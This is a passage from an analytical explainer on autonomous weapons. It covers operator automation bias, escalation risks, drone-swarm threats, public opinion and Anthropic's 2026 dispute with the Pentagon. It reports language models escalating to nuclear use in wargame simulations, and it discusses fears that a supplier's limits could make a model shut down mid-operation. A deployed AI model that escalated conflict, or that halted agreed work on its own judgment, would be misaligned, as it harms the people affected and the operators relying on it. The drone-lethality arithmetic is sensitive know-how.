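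Expertise in the task also seems to help. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. In all four studies without it, the participants were experts doing tasks from their own field. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who judged things they knew and cared little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. An officer who knows a district well may therefore resist bad advice better than these experiments suggest, if she has time to think.

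### How much does the operator contribute?

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure an operator's share in an outcome. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy and a foregone conclusion has none. For a weapon whose software makes a recommendation and whose operator then decides, the formula is:

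operator's share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Y is the software's recommendation, and Z is the outcome, either attack or no attack. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows the recommendation, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once they know it. In this model, any remaining uncertainty comes from the operator.

Suppose the software recommends an attack in half of all cases. If an officer follows every recommendation, anyone who knows the recommendation also knows the outcome, so H(Z | Y) is zero. Her share is therefore zero, even though she pressed the button for every attack. If she vetoes one recommended attack in ten and follows every other recommendation, H(Z | Y) is about 0.23 bits and H(Z) is about 0.99 bits, so her share is 24 per cent.

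This share measures the operator's influence, not the quality of her judgement. An operator who chose her vetoes by rolling a ten-sided die would also score 24 per cent, and one who ignored the software and decided every target by tossing a coin would score 100. A share near zero is a warning sign that approval has become a formality, but a high share is not evidence that the operator is protecting anyone.

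A low share doesn't prove automation bias either, because an operator may defer to the software when doing so gives better results. Douer and Meyer calculate what a perfectly rational operator would do if she knew exactly how reliable the software was. Her share falls below 20 per cent if the software is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other things, and is close to zero if it is more than three times as good. As software improves, careful operators will contribute less and less unless they have information that it lacks.

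One exception is an operator whose values differ greatly from the designers'. She can keep a share of 40 to 50 per cent even when the software is three times as good as she is. She might, for example, consider a civilian's death far worse than they did when they set the threshold for attack, in which case she is useful more for her reluctance to kill than for her eyesight.

### Blame without influence

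An operator with almost no influence can still take the blame. Douer and Meyer borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the operator bears the moral and legal responsibility, which shields the system's designers and the commanders who decided how fast she had to work. She may also blame herself for deaths she had no real chance of preventing.

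Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) gives a medical example. A radiotherapy machine kept stopping with obscure error messages, and operators had to press P to proceed, sometimes dozens or hundreds of times a day. The messages rarely meant anything, so pressing P became a habit. When the machine really malfunctioned, one operator restarted it several times and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. It would be unfair to put most of the blame on her, since the designers had taught her to ignore the warning.

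If an officer who approves targets on a screen has no time to check them and could not have refused to work at that pace, she deserves less blame than a commander who knowingly launches an unreliable weapon. In that case, investigators should start with whoever set the pace.

### Demand more of the operator, or do without her?

People draw opposite conclusions from this evidence. Some want the rules to demand more than a nominal approval. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American policy group ARI, proposes guaranteeing the operator at least five seconds to decide. That would rule out the most hurried approvals, but Lavender's critics already consider 20 seconds a rubber stamp. More time also helps only if the operator has something to examine, such as live video of the target or intelligence that the software didn't use. These checks slow the attack, and speed is a large part of why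 armies buy the software.

Others conclude that the human safeguard is overrated and that removing it would do less harm than critics fear. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, points out that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from people misidentifying their targets. Douer and Meyer think armies will eventually have to choose between letting advanced systems run without an operator and limiting their development. They warn that a compromise may keep people in the loop merely to satisfy regulations.

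The harm done by removing a person from the loop depends on how many of the software's mistakes she catches. In a hypothetical case, software recommends 100 targets, of whom 90 are fighters and 10 are civilians. If an officer approves all of them, removing her would not increase civilian deaths. Another officer, who has a video feed and a few minutes for each target, rejects 8 of the civilians and, by mistake, 9 of the fighters. Removing her would result in 8 more civilian deaths.

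The case for removing the person is therefore strong only when the officer approves everything. Even then, it doesn't make the autonomous version acceptable, because the software was already killing ten civilians in every hundred people and nobody was stopping it. If the army can give her the video feed and the extra minutes, it should do so before considering removing her. If jamming or speed makes that impossible, her approval adds little, and the software's error rate and the commander's limits on area and time matter much more.

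Armies could measure how often their operators catch errors by slipping known false targets into training exercises and counting how many the operators reject. The exercises would need to match the pace of war and the information operators have in it. A government that cites human approval as its safeguard should be able to report the result.

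## Would cheaper and safer attacks lead to more war and more killing?

Cheaper and safer attacks could lead to more war and more killing, even if each attack killed fewer people, but the evidence is thin and mostly concerns drones that people pilot. In surveys, Americans are only slightly more willing to support a war if it is fought with drones. In war games, officers retaliate less after losing a drone than after losing a crew. Autonomy matters more for violence that has so far required many people. With autonomous weapons, a small group could attack thousands of people at once, and a ruler could fire on a crowd without asking soldiers to do it. They might also help a small country defend itself against a large one.

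### Counting the attacks

If each of an army's attacks kills half as many civilians, but the army attacks more than twice as often, it kills more civilians in total. In a hypothetical example, an army that makes 100 attacks a year with piloted drones, killing an average of 0.4 civilians per attack, kills 40 civilians a year. If it switches to cheaper autonomous drones that kill an average of 0.2 per attack, and makes 300 attacks a year, it kills 60.

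This sum is incomplete, because some of the 200 extra attacks may replace something worse. Suppose R of them hit positions that the army would otherwise have shelled, killing one civilian each time. Without the new drones it would have killed 40 + R civilians, so buying them changes the toll by:

60 − (40 + R) = 20 − R

If the drones replace only 5 barrages, 15 more civilians die. If they replace 50, then 30 fewer die.

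R is hard to measure because there is no record of barrages that never happened. Ukrainian units turned to small drones partly because they ran short of shells in 2023 and 2024, which suggests that some drone attacks hit people the army couldn't otherwise have attacked. The total should also include soldiers, many of them conscripts. An army that triples its attacks may kill three times as many soldiers, however well its software avoids harming civilians.

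Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) apply the same reasoning to whole wars, where total deaths may rise even if each war kills fewer people, because governments may start more of them. They argue that governments might do so because attacking would bring less political backlash, but they give no data on how many more wars to expect.

### Wars without dead soldiers

A government that sends troops abroad risks their deaths, their families' anger and a lost election. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes soldiers' deaths as a political barrier to war. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) predicts that an aggressive nation with autonomous weapons would face less scrutiny at home, because its own soldiers would be safe.

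James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke (2015) tested part of this prediction for the US Army War College. They recruited more than 3,000 Americans online and showed each one of twelve mock news stories about a planned American attack in Yemen. The stories varied the means of attack (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) and the aim (fighting terrorists, punishing a state that threatened oil shipments, stopping mass killings or saving a government from its internal enemies). Whatever the aim, people supported drone attacks more than attacks by ground troops. But the gap was only about as large as the gap in support between men and women, and the aim of the attack also affected support. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones could tip a closely divided country towards war but would rarely make an unpopular war popular.

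Even that modest effect may be an overestimate. People who read that their leaders have chosen drones may infer something about the conflict itself, for example that it would be especially dangerous for troops. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020) reports three new versions of the experiment, in which participants were told that the choice between drones and ground troops depended on the weather. Support then no longer differed between the two options. In surveys of 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany, respondents preferred drone strikes to traditional operations, but telling them about the lower risk to service members made no significant difference.

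In an earlier experiment described in The American Prospect, mentioning possible civilian deaths reduced support for an attack even more than mentioning possible military deaths. If voters came to believe that autonomous weapons spare civilians, they might approve attacks they would now reject, whether or not that belief was true.

None of these surveys tracked opinion during a real war, when opposition can grow for years as more of the country's soldiers die. The respondents were also members of the public, not the leaders who order attacks. A lower threshold for using force may matter more for small strikes that few voters hear about than for an invasion that the whole country debates.

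Nearly all of this concerns drones in general. Walsh and Schulzke point out that autonomy adds no protection for pilots who are already far from the battlefield. But it does reduce the number of pilots an army needs. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), the defence researcher Burgess Laird expects large savings from doing without the rotating teams who operate today's drones. Needing fewer people could matter more than public opinion, because a government that runs out of volunteers must conscript people, pay them much more or stop fighting, and machines would let it put off that choice.

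Horowitz (2016) notes in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* that people once had the same fear about artillery and crewed aircraft. But they may have been right, since NATO might well have stayed out of the 1999 Kosovo war if it had needed to send infantry.

Walsh and Schulzke add that making war easier to start could sometimes be good, because governments might then intervene to stop mass killings. In Rwanda in 1994, Belgium withdrew its peacekeepers after extremists murdered ten of them, and the genocide went on for three months. But machines that select their own targets would have been a poor substitute for the peacekeepers. Many of the killers were civilians with machetes who lived beside their victims, and no target profile could have distinguished the killers from the victims.

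### Losing a drone instead of a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether the absence of a crew explains restraint like Russia's after the loss of its drone.

He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team had half an hour to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. In four teams' scenario, the aircraft was a drone. The other three teams read the same story, except that the aircraft carried four people, who all died. All three teams that lost a crew proposed striking Katunia, and none of the teams that lost a drone did. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one team agreed. Seven games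 are very few, but if the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been only a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams choosing strikes were exactly the three that lost a crew. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

This is a real advantage of uncrewed aircraft, whether or not anyone pilots them remotely, but it has limits. In another game, Lin-Greenberg found that players may be more willing to shoot down a drone because they expect little retaliation. The lost aircraft was also unarmed. When a weapon kills people, their government may not care that the attacker had nobody on board.

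In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a wargame with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the American president while many small Chinese militia boats confronted an aircraft carrier and its escorts near Taiwan. They first recommended how the navy should use a new AI-enabled weapon. Each team was told that the weapon was either accurate or inaccurate, and that its crew was either well or poorly trained. Whatever the teams advised, the president then used the weapon autonomously, and it misfired and killed Chinese militia members. The teams had to plan what to do next, facing a China that was trying either to escalate or to keep things as they were.

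China's posture changed what the teams chose, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training made no significant difference. This is worrying, because we would want experts to put tighter limits on a weapon they knew to be unreliable. But there were only about twelve teams for each combination of accuracy and training, so the researchers could have missed a moderate effect. The weapon also misfired in every game, so the results can't show whether an autonomous weapon is more likely to start a war than a crewed ship making the same mistake.

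### Machines reacting to machines

Autonomy adds a danger of its own if two armies' weapons respond to each other faster than people can intervene. Horowitz compares this with the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped send American share prices plunging within minutes. Imagine armed drones on both sides of a disputed border, with orders to attack anyone who attacks their own side:

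1. A drone mistakes a shepherd's gun for a rifle aimed at its own troops, and kills him.
2. The drones across the border detect the explosion and kill two of the soldiers who launched the first drone.
3. The first army's software treats this as a new attack and kills four people in return.

If each attack takes five seconds and kills twice as many people as the last, starting with one, eight attacks take about 40 seconds and kill 255 people. If people needed ten minutes to decide on each attack, the same sequence would take well over an hour, and someone could phone the other side to try to stop it.

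Laird adds that fear of such speed could start a war by itself, because a government that expects to lose its forces within minutes has a reason to strike first. If one army slows its attacks to signal that it wants to talk, the other side's software may also treat the pause as an opening and press forward. In Laird's gravest example, a hypothetical war in the Baltic region, NATO sends swarms against Russian air defences in Kaliningrad. Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same radars and command networks, so Moscow might think that NATO was trying to disarm it, and might use its nuclear weapons while it still could.

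The Kaliningrad example involves weapons aimed at radars and command posts. Small drones that hunt infantry don't threaten a nuclear arsenal, so they are more likely to cause rapid escalation at a border or between troops who already face each other. The pressure to strike first also depends on what would survive an enemy's attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on nuclear stability depends mainly on second-strike capability, meaning the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea has much less reason to strike first.

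Direct evidence is scarce. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report, describes an exploratory war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their weapons had, much as a government might by putting its forces on alert. One game can show that unintended escalation is conceivable, but not how likely it is.

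Researchers have also let language models play the leaders. Stanford HAI reports that all five models in one simulation escalated and sometimes used nuclear weapons. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute and concluded that nobody knows what causes models to escalate. These experiments are relevant to whether governments should let AI advise them about war, but a drone that compares heat shapes with a target profile does not decide whether to escalate a war.

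Horowitz doubts that armies would deploy weapons they can't predict, since such weapons would often fail at their missions. Engineers could also limit how fast the weapons respond, for example by making a drone wait ten minutes before answering an attack unless a person approves sooner. American regulators adopted similar rules after the flash crash, which pause trading in a share when its price moves too fast. But no authority can impose a pause on two enemy armies the way regulators can on every trader on an exchange, and each army would fear that the other had secretly removed its limit.

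The same fear drives an arms race. If one army's drones attack without approval, the other will lose exchanges in which its operators take ten seconds to approve an attack, so it stops requiring approval too, even if both would have preferred slower weapons. Each may also cut its testing short. In 2020, Laird expected Russia to rely on nuclear and hypersonic weapons instead of trying to match American spending on autonomous ones. But if Ukrainian investigators are right about the drone in Zaporizhzhia, by 2026 Russia was testing weapons that use cheap computers to select their own targets, so a country no longer needs a budget like America's to take part.

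### Slaughterbots

In November 2017, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute film. In it, a salesman shows off palm-sized drones that recognise a face, fly at it and fire a small explosive charge into the skull. He boasts that $25 million worth of them could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder members of Congress and student activists.

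Russell thinks autonomous weapons will become weapons of mass destruction because autonomy lets one person launch as many as he can buy. Without it, an army needs many soldiers to shoot 10,000 people, or many pilots to attack them with drones. Past genocides have needed thousands of participants, some of whom hesitated or hid their neighbours. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) also finds a strong case for classing swarms of armed, fully autonomous drones as weapons of mass destruction.

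Scharre, the former soldier who told the story of the girl with the goats, replied the following month that the film depends on several doubtful assumptions: governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, they would fail to keep them from terrorists, the terrorists would be capable of a huge coordinated attack, and nobody would have an effective defence. He pointed out that armed forces were already working on ways to jam, hack, net and shoot down small drones, and that even chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. Larger drones could blast through a wall, but a second layer of defence could stop whatever followed. Russell and three co-authors answered in January 2018 that they still found it plausible that the weapons could be scaled up to kill huge numbers of people.

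The war in Ukraine has since provided evidence for both of them. Both armies hang nets over roads, and the nets stop many drones. But jamming doesn't work against drones that have no radio link. It would also be very expensive for a country at peace to put nets over every street, school and bus stop, and an attacker could choose a town without nets.

Many people can die even when defences mostly work. Suppose an attacker releases 10,000 drones over a city. Half never find anyone, because people have run indoors. Nets, walls and guns stop 80 per cent of the rest, and half of those that get through miss. The attack still kills 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 500 people, although 95 per cent of the drones fail.

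A better objection is that attackers would struggle to get enough drones and explosive. Ukraine now builds millions of small attack drones a year, so Scharre's doubt about mass production looks weaker than it did in 2017, but those drones are much larger than the ones in the film. If each carries a kilogram of explosive, 10,000 of them need ten tonnes, which very few people could buy or hide. The film's drones would need far less. In 2018, a Swiss government research centre fired a three-gram charge at a model of a head and judged that a victim would be very unlikely to survive. Ten thousand such charges weigh 30 kilograms. The danger therefore depends partly on how small a drone can be and still fly well outdoors, recognise people and carry a charge.

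*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) gives another reason for doubt. Physical weapons run out of fuel and ammunition and need maintenance, so a single machine escaping human control would be more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe. This is convincing for a robot tank, but a swarm of exploding drones needs no resupply because each drone carries everything it will use.

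Ukraine's drone operation against Russian airfields in June 2025 shows how such an attack could work and what has limited it so far. Ukraine hid 117 drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia, past most of its defences, and used them to attack bombers. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation had taken a year and a half to prepare and had used a pilot for each drone. Autonomy would have removed the need for pilots, but Ukraine would still have had to smuggle the drones into Russia.

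### Armed groups

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns that terrorist groups as well as armies could use cheap drone swarms to hunt people. Armed groups already have drones. In the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, the Islamic State dropped grenades from hobby quadcopters. Suitable computers are easy to buy, and software that recognises people is free to download.

Autonomy would add little to most attacks, because a terrorist can already use a bomb, a rifle or a lorry. In Nice in 2016, one man with a lorry killed 86 people. But he died in the attack, and the police identified him within hours. An attacker using an autonomous drone could be in another country when it struck, and there would be no radio signal for investigators to trace. The drone could also find a particular person, such as a judge or a journalist, if software could recognise the face from the air. Murders of this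 kind seem a more immediate danger than the destruction of a city, because they need only a few drones and a little explosive.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that the weaker side may turn to terrorism when the stronger side fights with machines. Fighters who can't reach enemy soldiers may attack enemy civilians instead. Piloted drones flown from another continent create the same incentive, so this risk isn't specific to autonomous weapons.

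### The soldier who refuses

In August 1991, hardliners who had seized power in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin and thousands of protesters had gathered. The officers refused, and the coup soon collapsed. Rulers have always depended on people who might refuse. A general must persuade his officers, and they must persuade soldiers who may have relatives in the crowd.

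Autonomous weapons would reduce the number of people a ruler has to persuade to attack protesters. If clearing a square takes a thousand soldiers, he needs most of them to obey, and a few who refuse may embolden the rest. If it takes twenty technicians, he can choose people he trusts and pay them well. Piloted drones already make obeying easier, because a pilot doesn't have to stand in front of the people he attacks, but he can still see them and land the drone. Repression is the clearest case in which replacing people with machines removes a protection. More accurate software wouldn't help, because the protesters are the people the ruler wants to hit.

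But refusal often fails. In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters. A military court sent him to prison, and other units killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. Many dictators have had no trouble finding men who will shoot. Drones also can't arrest people, search houses or run a city afterward, so a ruler would still need police and officials, who could desert him, and technicians, who could sabotage the machines. Autonomous weapons would therefore be most useful to a ruler in the few days when a regime may fall, which is when a refusal can matter most.

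Nobody has published evidence of a government using autonomous weapons on a crowd of its own citizens, so this argument rests on history and on how the weapons work. It still deserves weight, because a government that no longer fears mutiny may be much harder to remove, and the harm could last for decades.

### Deterring an invader

Needing fewer soldiers could also protect a democracy from a larger neighbour. Before the invasion of 2022, Russia had more than three times as many people as Ukraine, and Ukraine can't replace its losses as easily. A weapon that lets one soldier do the work of five helps the side that is short of soldiers more. If a potential invader knows it will lose an army by crossing the border, it may not invade, and counting only attacks would leave out the lives this saves on both sides.

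Weapons aimed at objects could do much of this work. An invader needs tanks, trucks, aircraft and ships, which are easier to recognise than people. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) describes a war game about using long-range underwater drones to defend Taiwan. The drones showed promise for surveillance before a conflict, for countering mines and for swarming attacks in narrow waters, but they were vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait. Garlauskas concludes that they would be useful but not decisive.

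Autonomous anti-personnel weapons would help defenders most where invaders come on foot. In Ukraine, Russian infantry often advance in groups of two or three through ruined villages and belts of trees, with no vehicle for a sensor to find. Piloted drones kill many of them, but jamming protects others. A Ukrainian commander with too few soldiers to hold that ground has a strong reason to want drones that search it by themselves. If the last civilians have left, the risk of killing one is low, but the drones might still kill soldiers who are trying to surrender.

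It is harder to say whether such weapons would help defenders more than attackers. Russia can buy the same parts, and it has more money. Drones currently seem to favour whoever is dug in, because they make it dangerous to move in the open, but better software could also help an attacker clear trenches without losing infantry. RAND's war game suggests that crewed forces may deter better than machines. An enemy knows that killing an ally's soldiers may bring that ally into the war, whereas Lin-Greenberg's players treated the loss of a drone as minor. But the RAND players didn't necessarily see replacing crews with machines as a weaker commitment, so the evidence on deterrence is mixed.

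Advocates sometimes argue that better weapons shorten wars. A shorter war can kill fewer people even if more die each day. A war that kills 50 people a day for 100 days kills 5,000, while one that kills 20 a day for 400 days kills 8,000. But a weapon shortens a war only if it lets one side win or persuades both to stop. In Ukraine, both armies have enormous numbers of drones, neither can advance quickly, and the war has lasted almost five years. Replacing soldiers with machines could prolong such a stalemate by reducing exhaustion, which is one reason governments negotiate.

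## What do the public, soldiers and engineers think, and should it count?

Most people dislike the idea of machines killing without human control, but many accept it when a survey describes a defensive system or a benefit to their own troops. Small or older surveys suggest that soldiers and AI researchers are opposed too. Public opinion is relevant to Sparrow's claim that most people think sending a robot to kill someone expresses contempt for that person, but opinion can't show by itself that the weapons are wrong or unlawful.

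### Nine countries in 2026

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the most detailed recent survey. Early in 2026, the polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 people online for the study, 1,000 each in the United States, Britain, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate), so 4 is neutral. The first three uses don't directly involve killing and the last three do. Within each group, the software takes over more of the decision with each successive use. The table gives average ratings in four of the countries.

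| Use of AI | UK | Germany | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.50 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.15 | 5.47 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.91 | 4.99 | 5.52 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 4.85 | 5.41 |
| Suggesting attacks during combat | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.83 | 5.40 |
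| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.31 | 4.98 |

The last use was the least popular in all nine countries. Removing the human lowered support much more when the software killed people than when it disrupted radios. Even so, only the British average fell below neutral.

The same respondents also rated their agreement with three statements: that no machine should ever decide who lives or dies unless a human is in control, that autonomous weapons breach basic ethical norms, and that it is morally unacceptable to use lethal ones. Average agreement with the three ranged from 5.08 in China to 5.82 in Italy, again out of 7. These answers are hard to reconcile with the ratings in the table's last row. In Spain, for example, average agreement with the first statement was 6.09, yet the system that destroys enemy units by itself had an average rating of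 4.87.

Some respondents may have agreed with a principle that they abandon when they picture a specific case. But the question also described an easy case. "Defence system" might suggest something that shoots back at an invader, and "enemy units" could be tanks. The question also left out the possibility that the system would mistake a farmer for an enemy. So the survey can't show what people think of a drone that searches a belt of trees for anyone who looks like a soldier. Jungherr and colleagues expect people who oppose lethal autonomy in principle to object more strongly to an offensive weapon.

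General optimism about AI predicted support best. Respondents who were one point more convinced that AI benefits society rated the six uses 0.45 points higher on average, after adjusting for their other views, age, sex and education. Those who were one point more hawkish rated them 0.17 points higher. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy was almost unrelated to the average rating of the six uses. It was more strongly related to ratings of the fully autonomous system, which respondents one standard deviation more opposed in principle rated 0.17 points lower. But those one standard deviation more optimistic about AI rated that system 0.74 points higher.

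People who worried more about AI's risks were slightly *more* supportive of its military uses. The researchers had not expected this, and suggest that such people may want their own army to have a dangerous technology before its enemies do. A more mundane explanation is that some people choose high numbers whatever the question, which would also hide some of the effect of principled opposition.

The averages probably overstate public support a little, because people with stronger principled opposition were more likely to leave all six uses unrated. In France, 28.5 per cent of respondents said they couldn't assess any of them, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. The survey didn't cover Ukraine, Russia, Israel or India.

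### Older polls, and what they asked

Campaigners usually cite different polls. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019) reports that in December 2018, 61 per cent of 18,795 adults in 26 countries opposed using lethal autonomous weapons in war and 22 per cent supported it. Opposition was highest in Turkey, at 78 per cent, while India had more supporters than opponents. In an earlier round in January 2017, 56 per cent were opposed. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) also reports 61 per cent opposition, across 28 countries. Human Rights Watch's *Europe poll supports killer robots ban* (2019) reports a separate poll in ten European countries, in which almost three in four people wanted their governments to work for a treaty banning the weapons.

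Ipsos asked the same question in all three rounds. It first told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of the weapons, which suggests that something may be wrong with them. It then contrasted the weapons with current drones, "where humans select and attack targets". It didn't tell respondents what the weapons would attack, how accurate they were or what an army would use instead.

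In 2018, 72 per cent of Germans opposed the weapons when they heard that question. In 2026, the average German rated the defence system slightly above neutral. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine may have changed some minds, but the newer question was also worded more favourably. Comparing the polls can't separate the two effects, because both the questions and the respondents were different.

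Ipsos also asked opponents to choose their reasons from a list. In 2018, 66 per cent of them said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, 54 per cent said the weapons would be unaccountable, and 45 per cent feared technical failures. Since 61 per cent of those polled were opponents, about 40 per cent of everyone polled gave the moral reason. That is a large minority, but not the majority that Sparrow's argument from convention assumes, and people can agree that machines shouldn't kill without seeing such a killing as an insult to the victim.

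### What happens when the question promises a benefit

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports that 55 per cent opposed them and 53 per cent supported a ban. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, later asked a version of her question. He told some respondents to assume that the weapons would protect American troops, and others to assume that they would work better than the alternatives, and opposition fell.

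In Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), Carpenter objected that Horowitz's version prompted people to assume these advantages. Horowitz answered in Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he was testing the limits of the opposition she had found. If it had persisted under both prompts, it would have looked very strong, but he wrote that the results instead showed that "context matters".

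An invented example shows how they could both be right. Suppose that out of 100 people, 35 reject the weapons whatever the results, 20 accept them whatever the results, and 45 would accept them only if they saved lives. If pollsters mention no benefit, 80 people may oppose the weapons, but if they say the weapons would save lives, 65 may support them. Both results are accurate for the question asked, but campaigners against the weapons will quote the first and arms companies the second.

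Horowitz's version better reflects how people would respond in a real political debate, since a government that wants the weapons will surely advertise their benefits. It is less useful for learning what people think is right, because it mentions what their own side gains and leaves out the people under attack. Many supporters seem to think mainly about their own side anyway. Good Authority, a political science website, analysed the reasons Americans gave and found that supporters mostly wanted to protect "our troops" or national security. Few mentioned foreign civilians, and hardly anyone thought the weapons might reduce war crimes, which is Arkin's main argument for them.

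In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues describe an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting risks affected support in much the same way in all four countries, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. So people outside the United States also judge the weapons partly by how well they would work.

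Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed* that the stability of a person's attitude depends on moral conviction and on whether she cares about the weapon's inherent nature or its results. Someone who thinks machines must never choose whom to kill has no reason to change her mind when the software improves.

### Soldiers and researchers

The principle of unnecessary risk is supposed to benefit soldiers, but they may not want autonomous weapons. In Carpenter's survey, 73 per cent of active-duty military personnel opposed the weapons and 65 per cent opposed them strongly, the highest share of any group she examined. Sixty-three per cent of veterans were opposed. But the sample of about 1,000 Americans can't have included many people on active duty, so the exact percentage for that group is unreliable. Respondents also answered in 2013, before jamming had grounded piloted drones, and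 a Ukrainian drone pilot hunted by the enemy might answer differently.

AI researchers object more clearly. In 2019, the political scientist Baobao Zhang and her colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents were overwhelmingly opposed to others in their field working on lethal autonomous weapons, but much less opposed to work on military logistics. Their expertise gives their opinion extra weight on whether the software will fail in unfamiliar conditions, but not on whether a reliable machine should be allowed to kill.

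### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and already supplied the US defence department, lost military business over this issue. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the dispute from a court opinion. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. In February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused.

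Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", that without proper oversight they can't be relied on to show the judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary guardrails don't yet exist. He also wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and that Anthropic had offered to help the department make the systems more reliable.

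This is an objection to using the weapons now, not an objection in principle to machines that kill, and most of it would lapse if the software and safeguards became good enough. By contrast, Amodei called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, which better software wouldn't change. Asaro and Heyns object to autonomous weapons in principle, as Amodei does to surveillance, so Anthropic accepts little of the case made by campaigners who cite it as an ally.

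The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no wish to develop AI weapons that operate without human involvement and wanted only to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) quotes an Anthropic statement saying that the department's new contract language had made "virtually no progress" on preventing the uses the company objected to. In March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. He argued that a supplier's restrictions could make a model shut down in the middle of an operation.

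Courts have split over the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of two designations, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, calling the prospect of such shutdowns "deeply sobering". Anthropic has since asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The rulings concern the government's power to exclude a supplier and its motives for doing so, but do not decide whether a machine should choose whom to kill.

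The two sides disagree mostly about who should judge when a weapon is reliable enough. The department has a good point that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights. But "any lawful use" leaves the judgement about reliability to a buyer who may know much less than the maker about how the model fails. Anthropic's warning deserves some weight because it was about the company's own product and cost it business, though a reputation for caution is also worth money to an AI company.

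A refusal by one company may not stop much. A small drone that has lost its radio link can't connect to Claude, and the drones that investigators examined after the Zaporizhzhia deaths used a cheap module from ordinary resellers. Companies also change their policies. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped the promise in 2025. By February 2026, more than 100 Google workers were again asking for limits on the military's use of the company's models, as Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026) reports.

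### The dictates of public conscience

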